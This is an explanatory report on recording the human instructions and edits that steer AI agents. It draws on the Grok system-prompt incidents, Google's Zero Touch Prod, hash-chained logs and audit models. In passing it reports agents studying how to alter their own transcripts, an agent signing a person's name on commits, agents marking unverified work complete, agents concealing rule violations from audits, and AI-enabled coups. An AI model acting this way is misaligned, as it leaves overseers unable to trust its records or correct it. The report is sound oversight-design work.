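Spoken orders also persist in hospitals that have a good electronic system. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* examined an intensive care unit where doctors could enter orders on a computer, and found that 37 of 58 errors in giving drugs were associated with verbal orders. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (2012) cites an analysis of closed legal claims in which breakdowns in spoken communication accounted for around 85% of the adverse events linked to poor communication, compared with 4% for written communication. A log of written orders alone would therefore miss the instructions behind many of the errors. These figures don't prove that speech is riskier than writing, because that depends on how much of the communication was spoken.

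A microphone may not capture spoken instructions either. In a 2025 study of trauma rooms, *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, only 127 of 163 spoken medication orders (78%) were audible. Transcription software can't recover inaudible orders. A trauma room is far louder than Ruth's call, but the result should concern anyone who plans to rely on a recorder in a busy laboratory or on a factory floor.

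Relias Media's *Critical lab result policy cuts hospital's med errors* reports that staff at Mount Auburn, a hospital that used read-backs, recorded the physician's acknowledgement, name and pager number alongside the result in the hospital's computer system. This is close to a steering record, since a later reader can see what the laboratory reported and who confirmed receiving it.

### Recording everything or asking people to repeat it

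A team could record all its chats and calls and search them for instructions later, or it could require people to restate each instruction in a logged channel. The main advantage of recording everything is that nobody has to recognise an important remark when they make it. Ruth, for example, may have thought she was only commenting on the budget.

Instructions are a small part of what people say. Suppose a team produces 2,000 messages and spoken remarks a week, 20 of which are instructions to its agent. A filter that finds 90% of the instructions and wrongly flags 2% of everything else will flag 18 instructions and about 40 other items. Someone has to sort through all of these, roughly 58 in total, and the filter will still have missed two instructions. Keeping a complete archive also reduces people's privacy.

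Restating an instruction takes little storage and gives the sender a chance to correct it. But people have to do it consistently, and they are most likely to forget when they are busy or think the remark is trivial. If they restate 70% of the same 20 instructions, six never reach the log. Firms in regulated industries may also be fined for instructions left in unapproved channels.

Each method could catch instructions that the other misses. If they failed independently, only 3% of instructions would go unrecorded, or fewer than one a week. In practice the share would be higher, because a filter is also likely to overlook the offhand remarks that Ruth forgets to restate.

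Teams should probably capture project channels automatically, since the text already exists, and require a confirmed restatement only for major decisions, such as Ruth's change of objective. If people had to confirm every small correction, they would soon click "yes" without reading. Mount Auburn's laboratory made a similar compromise when it found that telephoning every critical result took too much time. It called only about a patient's first one, which still came to around 600 calls a month.

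The requirement should not depend only on people remembering it. The harness could refuse to change the agent's objective unless the request includes the identifier of a confirmed steering record. If Ruth then mentions cost on a call and nobody writes it down, the agent will keep ranking by accuracy, and she will notice when she sees the results. The team may lose an afternoon's work, but the log will not contain an unexplained change of objective. Imre could still get round the rule by editing the task tracker or the instruction file himself, because a bridge that monitors messages does not detect edits.

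## Logging direct edits to code, prompts and settings

Imre kept crashed runs out of the results table by adding one line to the agent's instruction file. A direct edit like this can steer an agent more strongly than a message, because it affects every session that loads the file until somebody removes the line. A message usually affects only the session that receives it.

| What a person edits | What one changed line affects | What a later transcript may contain |
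|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model | Every conversation from then on | Changed answers, without the line that caused them |
| A memory file, where an agent keeps notes between sessions | Every session that reads the note | A note that the agent seems to have written |
| The reward function, a formula that scores a model's behaviour during training | Everything the model learns afterwards | Nothing, because the edit came before the conversation |
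| A permission setting | What the agent can open, change or send | An action that failed yesterday and works today |

The reward function is probably the hardest of these to trace. Suppose that a team trains a model to choose between methods of removing duplicates, and scores each choice by

*R* = *d* − *wc*

Here *d* is the percentage of duplicates found, *c* is the cost of a run in dollars and *w* sets how much cost matters. In the invented figures for Ruth's project, one method finds 71% of duplicates for $9 and another finds 94% for $12. With *w* = 5 they score 26 and 34, so training favours the more accurate method. With *w* = 8 they score −1 and −2, so it favours the cheaper one. Whoever changes that digit decides how the model will weigh cost in every project that uses the model. Changing the digit back does not undo the effect, because the model keeps what it has learned until someone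 retrains it or restores an earlier copy.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them read, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk had not been involved, that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, that the system was working as it should, and that he was glad the prompts were open.

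He had a point, since outsiders did find the line by reading the prompt. But an open prompt contains only the current text. Someone who read it after the reversal would have found nothing unusual, and could not have learned who added the line, when, or how many answers it affected.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change "circumvented" the company's code review process for prompts, in which a colleague is supposed to check an edit before it takes effect.

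Outsiders could confirm only part of this:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| In February, the prompt contained the line about Musk and Trump | Users who read it, and Babuschkin |
| An employee added it without asking, and Musk was not involved | Babuschkin |
| In May, Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations | Many users, and reporters at CNBC and Gizmodo |
| An edit to the prompt caused this | xAI |
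| The edit was unauthorised and bypassed review | xAI |

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed the pattern, and that X appears to have since deleted many of Grok's replies. xAI did not publicly name the person who made the May edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what happened to those involved, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that it did not explain how anyone had such access to the prompt.

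Grok's own explanations cannot replace records of who edited its prompt. In several replies, it claimed it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. After xAI's statement, it blamed a "rogue employee". A chatbot can repeat a public explanation without access to such records.

The edits may have left a trace inside xAI. The company gave a time for the May edit and knew the February employee's previous job, so somebody there probably consulted a log or found the person responsible. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that two people changed the instructions of a widely used chatbot without approval, and that outsiders had to rely on the company to explain how.

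The word "circumvented" could describe two different failures. The employee may have added the change to the company's code repository without waiting for a reviewer, in which case the repository should contain a dated entry under some account. Or they may have edited the live prompt directly, and the repository might have no record of the change. A stricter approval rule would prevent only the first failure. To prevent the second, xAI would have to remove people's access to the live prompt.

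The times are also incomplete. xAI wrote "3:15 AM PST", but California is on daylight time in May, so the edit happened at 10:15 UTC if the company meant local time and at 11:15 UTC if it meant PST. The statement gives no time for the repair, though Heise reports that Grok returned to normal after a few hours. But on 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company attributed that answer to the same change. Part of the edit may have survived the first repair, or one of the reports may be slightly wrong. A list of prompt versions with a start and end time for each would show which explanation is right.

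### Did xAI's remedies hold?

xAI promised three things in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The first promise had failed at least once by July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the text that xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and did not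 find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested that the company update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

The gap misled people who relied on the public prompts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI publicly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 10 July, Willison guessed that this line and a neighbouring one had caused the problem. Two days later, he added that xAI blamed instructions it had never published. His guess may still be partly right, since xAI's account comes from the party at fault, but nobody could have found the other instructions in the public record.

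The record had some value, because when xAI corrected two further problems in mid-July, the new lines appeared as public commits on GitHub. The evidence for 2026 is thinner and less encouraging. Willison wrote that year that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory publishing the system prompts of its chat products. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, listed the last commit to xAI's repository as six months old, though it also called the repository "actively updated". A chatbot's prompt rarely goes six months without a change, so xAI has probably stopped publishing every version. In July 2026 the company released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the main system prompt. It published everything in a single commit, so readers could see the prompt as it stood that day but none of the earlier edits.

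Round-the-clock monitoring did not prevent a long failure either. xAI says the July update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, and that it noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it switched the chatbot off. It is not known whether the extra review checks worked. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so a reviewer may have approved it without realising which instructions it would bring back.

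Complete prompts would also not reveal other kinds of edit. According to The Decoder, tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspects xAI adjusted the model another way, such as by further training. When someone asked for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

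People can also suspect a hidden instruction where there is none. In July, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. This looks like the result of a hidden instruction, but xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. That explanation is plausible, but only someone with the full history of prompts and training settings could check it.

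### Permission changes made on an agent's advice

Sometimes a person makes an edit because the agent suggested it. Suppose Imre's agent fails to open a folder and advises him to give its account access to the whole storage drive, which he does on the drive's settings page. The agent's action log contains a failed attempt and later a successful one, and the drive's log contains a change by Imre, but neither log connects the change to the agent's advice.

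Newecki discusses this problem in *Your Agent Has Two Logs. One of Them Doesn't Exist Yet* and credits the idea to Daniel Nwaneri, who calls it "induced authorization". In Nwaneri's example, an engineer widens a permission on an agent's advice, and the agent's log looks normal because the agent only gave advice. The example is hypothetical, but it requires no unusual behaviour from the engineer or the agent.

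Newecki is building CORE, a system that controls what software agents may change. It stores who approved each proposal and when, and a dangerous proposal without a recorded approver fails validation. He admits that CORE does not log what he does when applying a proposal also requires him to add an account or widen a permission. He also writes the rules CORE enforces by hand, and no entry links a new rule to the finding that prompted it.

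An investigator who finds only the drive's log will blame Imre for a careless decision. If she finds only the agent's log, she may think the agent bypassed a restriction. She needs one record of the permission change that includes the agent's advice, what Imre understood he was granting, and how much access the task required. The record should show that the agent suggested the change and Imre authorized it. Anyone else who has to approve the change should see the advice too, or they may assume Imre worked out for himself what access the agent needed.

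The record should also contain an end date. As Newecki points out, a widened permission remains in force until somebody removes it, even if the agent never uses it again. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes how the company avoids this with temporary grants. Staff get sensitive access only on request, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and typically for less than a day. If Imre's grant had expired that evening, it could not have exposed the drive a month later.

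### Making version control the only route

Version control is software that keeps every past version of a set of files, together with a record of each change. Git, the most widely used program of this kind, groups changes into commits, each with an author's name, a time, a message and the lines that changed. Software teams commonly use it for code, but the same teams may edit prompts in a web form and permissions on a settings page. To log all of these edits, a team could proceed as follows:

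1. Put everything that steers the agent into one repository, including system prompts, instruction and memory files, reward functions, permission settings and the name of the model in use.
2. Let the running system load these files only from an approved commit, and remove people's ability to edit the live copies.
3. Require a second person to approve any commit that affects a product or other people's work.
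4. Take the author's name from a verified login or a cryptographic signature.
5. Reject any commit that lacks the identifier of a steering record, so that each change leads back to an instruction.
6. At the start of every session, log the identifier of the commit and the complete text of instructions that the model receives.

For Ruth's change of objective, Imre would replace "most accurate first" with "cheapest first" in a file, cite the record of her remark, and send the change to her for approval. She would see the exact words the agent was about to follow and could correct them before it started on the new ranking.

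The second step is essential because if Imre can still edit the live instruction file, the repository will contain only the edits that people remembered to put there, as happened with xAI's published prompts. Google enforces a similar rule for most of its production systems with a tool called Binary Authorization for Borg, which helps ensure that staff cannot change source code, run programs or configure jobs without a colleague's review.

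Names need the fourth step because Git, by default, accepts any author name typed into its settings. An agent can fill in that field as easily as a person can, and in Konrad's project an agent put Konrad's name on 74 commits. A signature is better evidence, as long as the agent cannot use the signing key.

The sixth step is for failures like Grok's in July. The text that a model receives often comes from several files that a program combines, so a reviewer who reads each file may not notice that a code change has brought back an old paragraph. To save space, a team can store each distinct version of the complete text once and log only its hash for each session. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the text does. In xAI's case, an unfamiliar hash would have appeared in the log at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and a reviewer could have compared the new text with the old.

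Google acknowledges that its review tool can slow down early development and experiments, and that some workloads must always run without it. This matters for AI research, where someone may adjust a reward function ten times in an afternoon. For experiments, the team could drop the approval requirement and have a script commit the files at the start of each run. Nobody would have to wait, and the log would still contain the time, the account and the changed lines. The researcher would need to add a reason only for the version she keeps.

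### Which lines a person wrote

A commit identifies the account that saved a change, but the account's owner may not have written it. The command "git blame" finds the last commit to change each line. *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that the command cannot show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a standard proposed by the code editor company Cursor, defines a record that divides a file into ranges of lines and labels each range "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. To find where line 12 came from, a reader runs git blame to get the commit, opens the trace for that commit and finds the range that includes line 12. The trace may also contain a hash of the text, which still matches if someone moves the passage to another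 file.

Other companies took up the idea quickly. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the supporters. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a working version that writes the records through Claude Code hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. With every commit, the open-source tool agentdiff stores a signed record that includes the agent, model, line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt.

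These tools would help the investigator in Ruth and Imre's case, but they mainly record whether a person or a model wrote a line, and she needs to know which person wrote or requested it. Agent Trace has a field for the model's identity but none for the person's. A line that Imre typed would be labeled "human", and she would have to get his name from the commit. If he had typed it at Ruth's request, Ruth's name would appear in neither the trace nor the commit. The label "mixed" is also vague. If an agent writes a paragraph of instructions and a person reverses its meaning by inserting the word "not", the whole paragraph may be labeled "mixed".

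The reverse error is also possible. If Ruth tells the agent to rewrite the ranking rule, the new lines will be correctly labelled "ai", but the decision was hers. The link to the conversation is therefore more useful for accountability than the label, but the standard makes that link optional, and its smallest valid record omits it. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format with one part for what code was produced and by whom, and another for the session that produced it.

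### Hand edits during a session

An agent's hooks run when the agent does something, so they may miss edits a person makes to the same file in an ordinary text editor. Agent Trace leaves implementers to solve a similar problem, which is how to track changes made by a script that the agent wrote. Cursor suggests saving a copy of the files before and after the script runs and comparing the two.

The same method can catch people's edits if the harness compares the files at the end of each agent action with the files at the start of the next. Any difference came from something other than those two actions. If the instruction file has 41 lines when the agent finishes an action at 15:44 and 42 when it starts the next at 15:46, the harness can store the added line with both times.

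The comparison does not show who made the edit. It could have been Imre, another agent working in the same folder or a program that tidies code automatically. The harness could rule out known programs and then display a question to whoever is logged in: "Someone added 'leave crashed runs out of the results table'. Was this you, and who wanted it?" Imre could answer in ten seconds, while he still remembered his reason.

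Edits made during an agent's action are harder to separate from the agent's own, such as when Imre changes a file ten minutes into a 20-minute experiment the agent is running. A program that monitors the folder continuously would record the time of the edit and could often identify the process that made it. The team could also give the agent its own user account on the computer, so that the operating system can distinguish its edits from Imre's.

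### Emergency access and Zero Touch Prod

When every change needs approval, the approver will eventually be unavailable in an emergency. Engineers plan for this with *break-glass access*, which lets someone bypass normal review in an emergency. Using it raises an alert, and someone later examines how it was used. The name comes from fire alarms behind a glass pane, which anyone can break but not without others noticing.

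The most developed public example is Google's Zero Touch Prod, a set of rules and tools for its production systems, the computers that serve real users. In a case study, Google explains that every change must come from automation, pass a check by software, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Engineers who want to run a risky command send it to a program called a proxy:

1. The proxy logs the request and each check it performs.
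2. It checks whether the person belongs to a group that may run the command.
3. For a sensitive command, it waits until someone from a second group approves.
4. It runs the command and returns the output.

The production servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers must otherwise go through the proxy. The proxy passes on the identity of the person who made the request instead of acting under its own name. A chat bot that relays instructions under its own credentials, as CNOE's does, loses the requester's identity.

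Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Two Google engineers, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), explain the method in their conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*. They set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of the company's written post-mortems and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides give no sample size and describe the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", which may be a narrower group than all outages. The engineers also report that the savings were significantly larger than the cost of adopting the system. The estimate is evidence that careful engineers often cause damage through direct access, but it covers only outages and does not measure how many unrecorded changes to an AI system the same controls would catch.

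Czapiński and Wolafka also give a simple argument about numbers. If each of *n* engineers has an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each person with write access to a system prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of making an unapproved edit, the chance that at least one of them does is under 1.4% for a team of 14 and over 75% for 1,400. The 0.1% is an assumption, but a company that gives 1,400 people write access should expect an unapproved edit sooner or later, even if nearly all of them are careful.

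The talk describes what happens when the controls themselves fail. If the approval service is down, an engineer may act alone after giving a reason, and this should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy cannot reach a system it depends on, it can store its log locally. If the proxy is down, engineers can request temporary membership of the groups with direct access. By 2024 Google had tightened this, requiring a colleague's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services. The one exception is when staff are locked out of a system entirely. Google keeps the keys for that offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a full transcript of any session that uses them.

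These controls are expensive to build and maintain. Google also notes that the proxy can become a single point of failure, that a mistake in its policy can grant the wrong access, and that engineers who prefer to connect directly may resist it. If break-glass access is much easier than normal review, people will also use it when there is no emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka therefore recommend counting how often that happens.

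An AI company could likewise have different rules for stopping a system and changing it. Anyone on duty should be able to switch off a chatbot that is posting hate speech, with an automatic record and a review the next day. Adding a line to its prompt should require a second person, even in an emergency, because a hasty correction can do as much harm as the original fault.

### When the person making the edit runs the company

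So far the editor has been a well-meaning colleague or a careless employee, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people at the top who might use AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work instead, a small group that controls the systems may no longer need anyone else's consent. One danger the paper discusses is AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve everyone but actually serve one person.

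Unlogged edits would make such a plan easier. An executive who can privately change a prompt, a reward function or a permission could direct thousands of agents without giving an order that an employee might question. Requiring a named commit and a second person's approval for the same change would restore some of the need for cooperation that automation removes, because the executive would have to persuade someone. It would also create a record that may later reach a board, a court or a journalist.

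The Grok cases are weak evidence for this worry. Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved in the February edit, and no public evidence shows that a senior person ordered the May edit. The cases do show that one person's edit can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience about politics, and that outsiders may not be able to find out who was behind it.

Senior insiders may also control the log. Someone who runs the company can appoint the reviewers, order an engineer to disable the check, or declare an emergency and use the break-glass route. Newecki's project shows the problem on a small scale, with no suggestion of bad faith. He writes the rules, approves the proposals and is building the whole system alone, so CORE's log protects other people from his mistakes better than it could protect them from deliberate misuse on his part.

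Requiring approval from several people gives less protection than it seems if they all answer to the same boss. If three approvers would each approve an improper request 80% of the time, and decide independently, all three would approve it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If each expects to lose their job for refusing, their decisions are not independent, and the third approver adds little protection.

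Google limits the power of any single employee by trying to prevent anyone from accessing its most critical services without a colleague's approval. But somebody sets those rules, so a company that wants to guard against its own leaders should log every change to the rules, as it would for any other file that steers the system. It should also send copies of the log to someone the leaders cannot dismiss, since they could otherwise have the entries altered.

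A chief executive, however, can order a biased prompt openly, with a named commit, a willing reviewer and a complete steering record. When a journalist asked whether the "rogue employee" was Musk, Grok replied that he would not have to sneak around to change its prompt, though a chatbot's reply is not evidence of what happened. The log of an open order would show who made the decision, but it would restrain the chief executive only if someone outside their control could read it and had the power to object.

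## Checking that the log is complete and unaltered

The log a company gives to a board member or journalist can be faulty in two ways. It lacks *integrity* if someone changed or removed entries afterwards, and it lacks *completeness* if some interventions were never recorded. Nobody had altered the log of Ruth and Imre's project, but it still misled the investigator because three of the five human inputs were never recorded.

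Software can check in seconds whether a log has been altered. Checking that the log is complete is much harder, because the tester has to find evidence of missing instructions outside the log.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

The usual safeguard for integrity is a *hash chain*, in which the hash, or fingerprint, of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

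Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier hash. With invented hashes, much shorter than real ones, a log of three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash if someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, Imre: rank the methods by accuracy | 7c1e | 7c1e |
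| 2 | 14:00, Ruth: cost matters more than accuracy | b204 | 18d3 |
| 3 | 15:45, Imre: leave crashed runs out of the table | 59af | 0a77 |

Suppose somebody later replaces "Ruth" with "Imre" in the second entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 18d3 where the log has b204. She also gets a different hash for the third entry, although its text is unchanged, because that hash depends on the one before it. Deleting the second entry, or inserting a new one before it, would also produce mismatched hashes.

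A careful forger would also recompute the later hashes, replacing the originals with 18d3 and 0a77. The altered log would then pass every internal check. An auditor could detect the change only if someone else had kept a copy of 59af, the latest hash before the forgery. Because 59af depends on every earlier entry as well as the last one, the auditor doesn't need a second copy of the log. The copied hash also exposes deletions from the end of the log. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, but that chain no longer ends in 59af.

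The copy has to be kept somewhere the forger can't reach. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, suggests a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain, and points out that an append-only log on the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. A small company could get most of the benefit by emailing the latest hash to its auditor every hour. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol that grades audits of agents by how independent they are.

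AI agents could also forge a log, so it must be kept where the agent cannot reach it. METR and Redwood Research studied the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found agents studying how to alter their own transcripts (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Hourly copies also make it harder to backdate an entry. Suppose Imre forgets to record Ruth's 14:00 remark, remembers at 17:30 and enters it with the time 14:04. The hash the auditor received at 15:00 doesn't cover his entry, so she knows he added it after 15:00. She has no reason to accuse him of anything, but she can ask him to correct the time.

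The technique is much older than AI agents. Brömme traces it to Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping digital documents. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, worked out what a log's keeper must prove when nobody trusts that keeper. They arranged the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, so that the proof for a single entry stays short even in a log with millions of entries.

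Khan and Kumar built a chain into Soei, their system for recording the work of coding agents, and ran it on their 45 real sessions. The ledger took up 20% as much space as the raw transcripts, and the prototype could check about 126,000 events a second. At that speed, a chain with one event for each of the study's 102,233 raw records would take less than a second to verify. Storage space and checking time are therefore weak reasons to leave a log unprotected.

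Their ledger leaves out the text of prompts and messages, partly because raw transcripts can contain passwords and similar secrets. They found credential-like text in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Brömme likewise recommends keeping sensitive text in the company's own storage and sending only its hash outside. The hash can confirm that a surviving copy of Ruth's message is genuine, but it can't be used to recover the message if the company has deleted it.

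A harmless change of format can also look like tampering. If one program stores the time as "14:00" and another exports it as "2 pm", the hashes will differ even though the meaning is the same. Both systems above therefore convert each event to a fixed format before hashing it.

### What the chain cannot show

If Ruth's remark never enters the log, the chain runs directly from Imre's first entry to his next one, and every hash is correct. The auditor will find no gap, because the chain links only the entries that somebody made. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, since an unlogged instruction never received a number. Brömme accepts this limit, and adds that someone who controls the recording software could suppress the real message and log a harmless substitute, which the chain would then protect.

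A hash chain preserves false and unsupported entries as well as true ones. In Khan and Kumar's sessions, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (58%), the record contains no check of the work between the last edit and the item being marked "completed". Hashing those entries would prove that the agent marked the items complete, and when, but not that the work was done.

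A tamper-proof log may make matters worse if readers assume it is complete. *Human intervention log* (Choi, 2026) recommends a single append-only file for recording each time a person has to step in for an automated agent, and warns that half-logged interventions are worse than none because they imply completeness. That is too pessimistic, since a partial log still lets an investigator establish some of what happened. But the warning is a good reason to publish an estimate of what the log has missed along with it.

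### Finding changes that nobody recorded

*Reconciliation* means comparing the changes in a system with the log entries that should account for them, much as accountants compare a bank statement with a company's books. If a team keeps its files under version control, it can get a full list of changes from the version history. Otherwise, it has to save copies of its files and settings at regular times and compare them.

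Suppose that a team finds 400 changes in a month to the prompts, code, settings and instruction files that govern its agents. It tries to match each change to an entry in the log:

| Explanation in the log | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made the change during a recorded session | 352 | 88% |
| A person made the change and recorded it | 36 | 9% |
| None | 12 | 3% |

Three per cent is the wrong figure for judging how well the log covers people, because it is a share of all changes, including the agents' 352, which software logs automatically. If all 12 unexplained changes turn out to be hand edits, people made 48 edits and recorded only 36 of them, or 75%.

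Some of the 12 may have harmless explanations. A program that tidies code could have made them, or an engineer may have used break-glass access and not yet filed the review. Twelve cases are few enough for someone to ask the people involved while they still remember.

Matching changes to instructions can go wrong if the team relies on timing. Khan and Kumar looked for cases in which one agent session used a file from another, and linked 24 pairs of sessions by comparing content. The median gap was 8.8 days, and a rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24. The study doesn't show how many links the content comparison missed, because the 24 pairs are only the ones it found. A team that used a short time window to match changes to instructions could miss links too, since Ruth might well ask for something on a Monday that Imre does a week later.

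The team should also look for entries with no matching change. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 attempts to change a file (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that records an edit when the agent requests it would list 40 changes that never happened, and an investigator could blame one of them for a fault it did not cause. A tool that replays only part of each transcript can also leave out old entries. Khan and Kumar calculate that replaying only 2 MiB of each transcript would lose 48.1% of the material.

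Regular copies of a prompt miss any change that is undone before the next copy. If someone adds a line at noon and deletes it at six that evening, the copies taken at midnight before and after will be identical, though the line could have affected thousands of answers. Logging a hash of the complete prompt at the start of every session would reveal the change if a session began during those six hours.

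A more basic weakness is that reconciliation, like "git blame", shows who made a change but not who wanted it. The agent may have made some of the 352 changes in the first row because Ruth phoned Imre, so even a month with no unexplained changes doesn't prove that the log contains every instruction.

### Estimating the capture rate from two lists

To estimate how many instructions are missing, the team needs a second list that doesn't depend on the log. The team could ask everyone on the project to write down, for a week, each time they tell an agent or its operator to do something differently.

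Suppose that the log contains 60 interventions, the diaries contain 40, and 30 appear in both. The log therefore caught 30 of the 40 in the diaries, or 75%. If the diaries are a fair sample of everything people did, the log also caught about 75% of the total, and 60 is 75% of 80. In general,

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items they share. Ecologists use the same formula to count fish in a lake. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The team knows of 70 interventions in all, because 60 and 40 make 100 and 30 of those are duplicates. The formula suggests that about 10 more are in neither list.

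These figures are hypothetical, and the 75% estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 diary entries. A 95% confidence interval for the capture rate runs from about 60% to 86%, which implies a total of 70 to 100 interventions. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If the analyst misses three matches, for example by failing to recognise that "told it to go cheaper" in a diary is the same intervention as "changed ranking rule" in the log, the overlap falls to 27 and the estimated capture rate to 68%.

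The formula assumes that the chance of an intervention entering the diary doesn't depend on whether it is in the log. This assumption often fails, because the offhand remarks that people don't think to log tend to be the ones they've forgotten by the end of the day. Suppose the team made 40 such remarks on top of the 80 interventions and recorded none of them in either list. The true total is then 120, and the log contains half of it. But the log still has 60 items and the diary 40, with 30 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 80 and a capture rate of 75%.

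The estimate also misses deliberate concealment, for the same reason. Someone who hides an instruction from the log won't write it in a diary for the auditors. Hidden instructions therefore change none of the three numbers, and the estimate is the same whether he hid none or 40. The opposite error occurs if people use the diary mainly for things they forgot to log, because the overlap will then be too small and the log will look less complete than it is.

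A better second list would come from a source the participants don't control, such as a sample of recorded calls or the chat service's own archive. The team could also measure capture directly by sending test instructions through each channel. If all 20 test messages in a chat channel reach the log, the channel could still be losing up to 14% of messages, since a channel with that loss rate would pass the test about one time in 20. The test also measures only the software, so it can't show whether Ruth would have used that channel.

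Missing interventions inflate a company's autonomy figures, and an outsider could use even a rough capture rate to correct for this. The team could also use it to decide which channel to repair first.

### More auditing can mean better hiding

Checking an incomplete log more often may lead to better-hidden violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an AI agent that can break a rule and make an effort to hide it. In the model, stronger auditing deters some violations, but the agents that still break the rule hide it better. The paper starts from the economist Gary Becker's principle that a penalty deters when its expected size exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough.

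An example with invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. An agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 20 if an audit finds out. The agent can hide the violation so that an audit finds it only 40% of the time, but the effort lowers its payoff by 3.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost if it doesn't hide | Expected cost if it hides | What the agent does | Violations caught |
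|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 3 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.6 | Breaks the rule openly | 20% |
| 40% | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 = 6.2 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 16% |

Doubling the audits has made this agent harder to catch. The extra audits still deter some agents, since one that would gain only 5 breaks the rule at the lower audit rate and stops at the higher one. But the share of violations caught falls from 20% to 16%, and anyone who looked only at the number found might think that the problem had nearly gone away. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* also concludes from the paper that a falling detection rate among the remaining violators doesn't mean there is less to detect.

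Gans and Holden also find conditions under which even rare audits deter every type of agent in the model. Evidence must survive the attempt to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance which actions an audit will cover, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty. In the example, if audits happen 1% of the time and the penalty is 2,000, an agent loses 20 on average by breaking the rule openly and 11 by breaking it and hiding it. Both losses are larger than the gain of 10.

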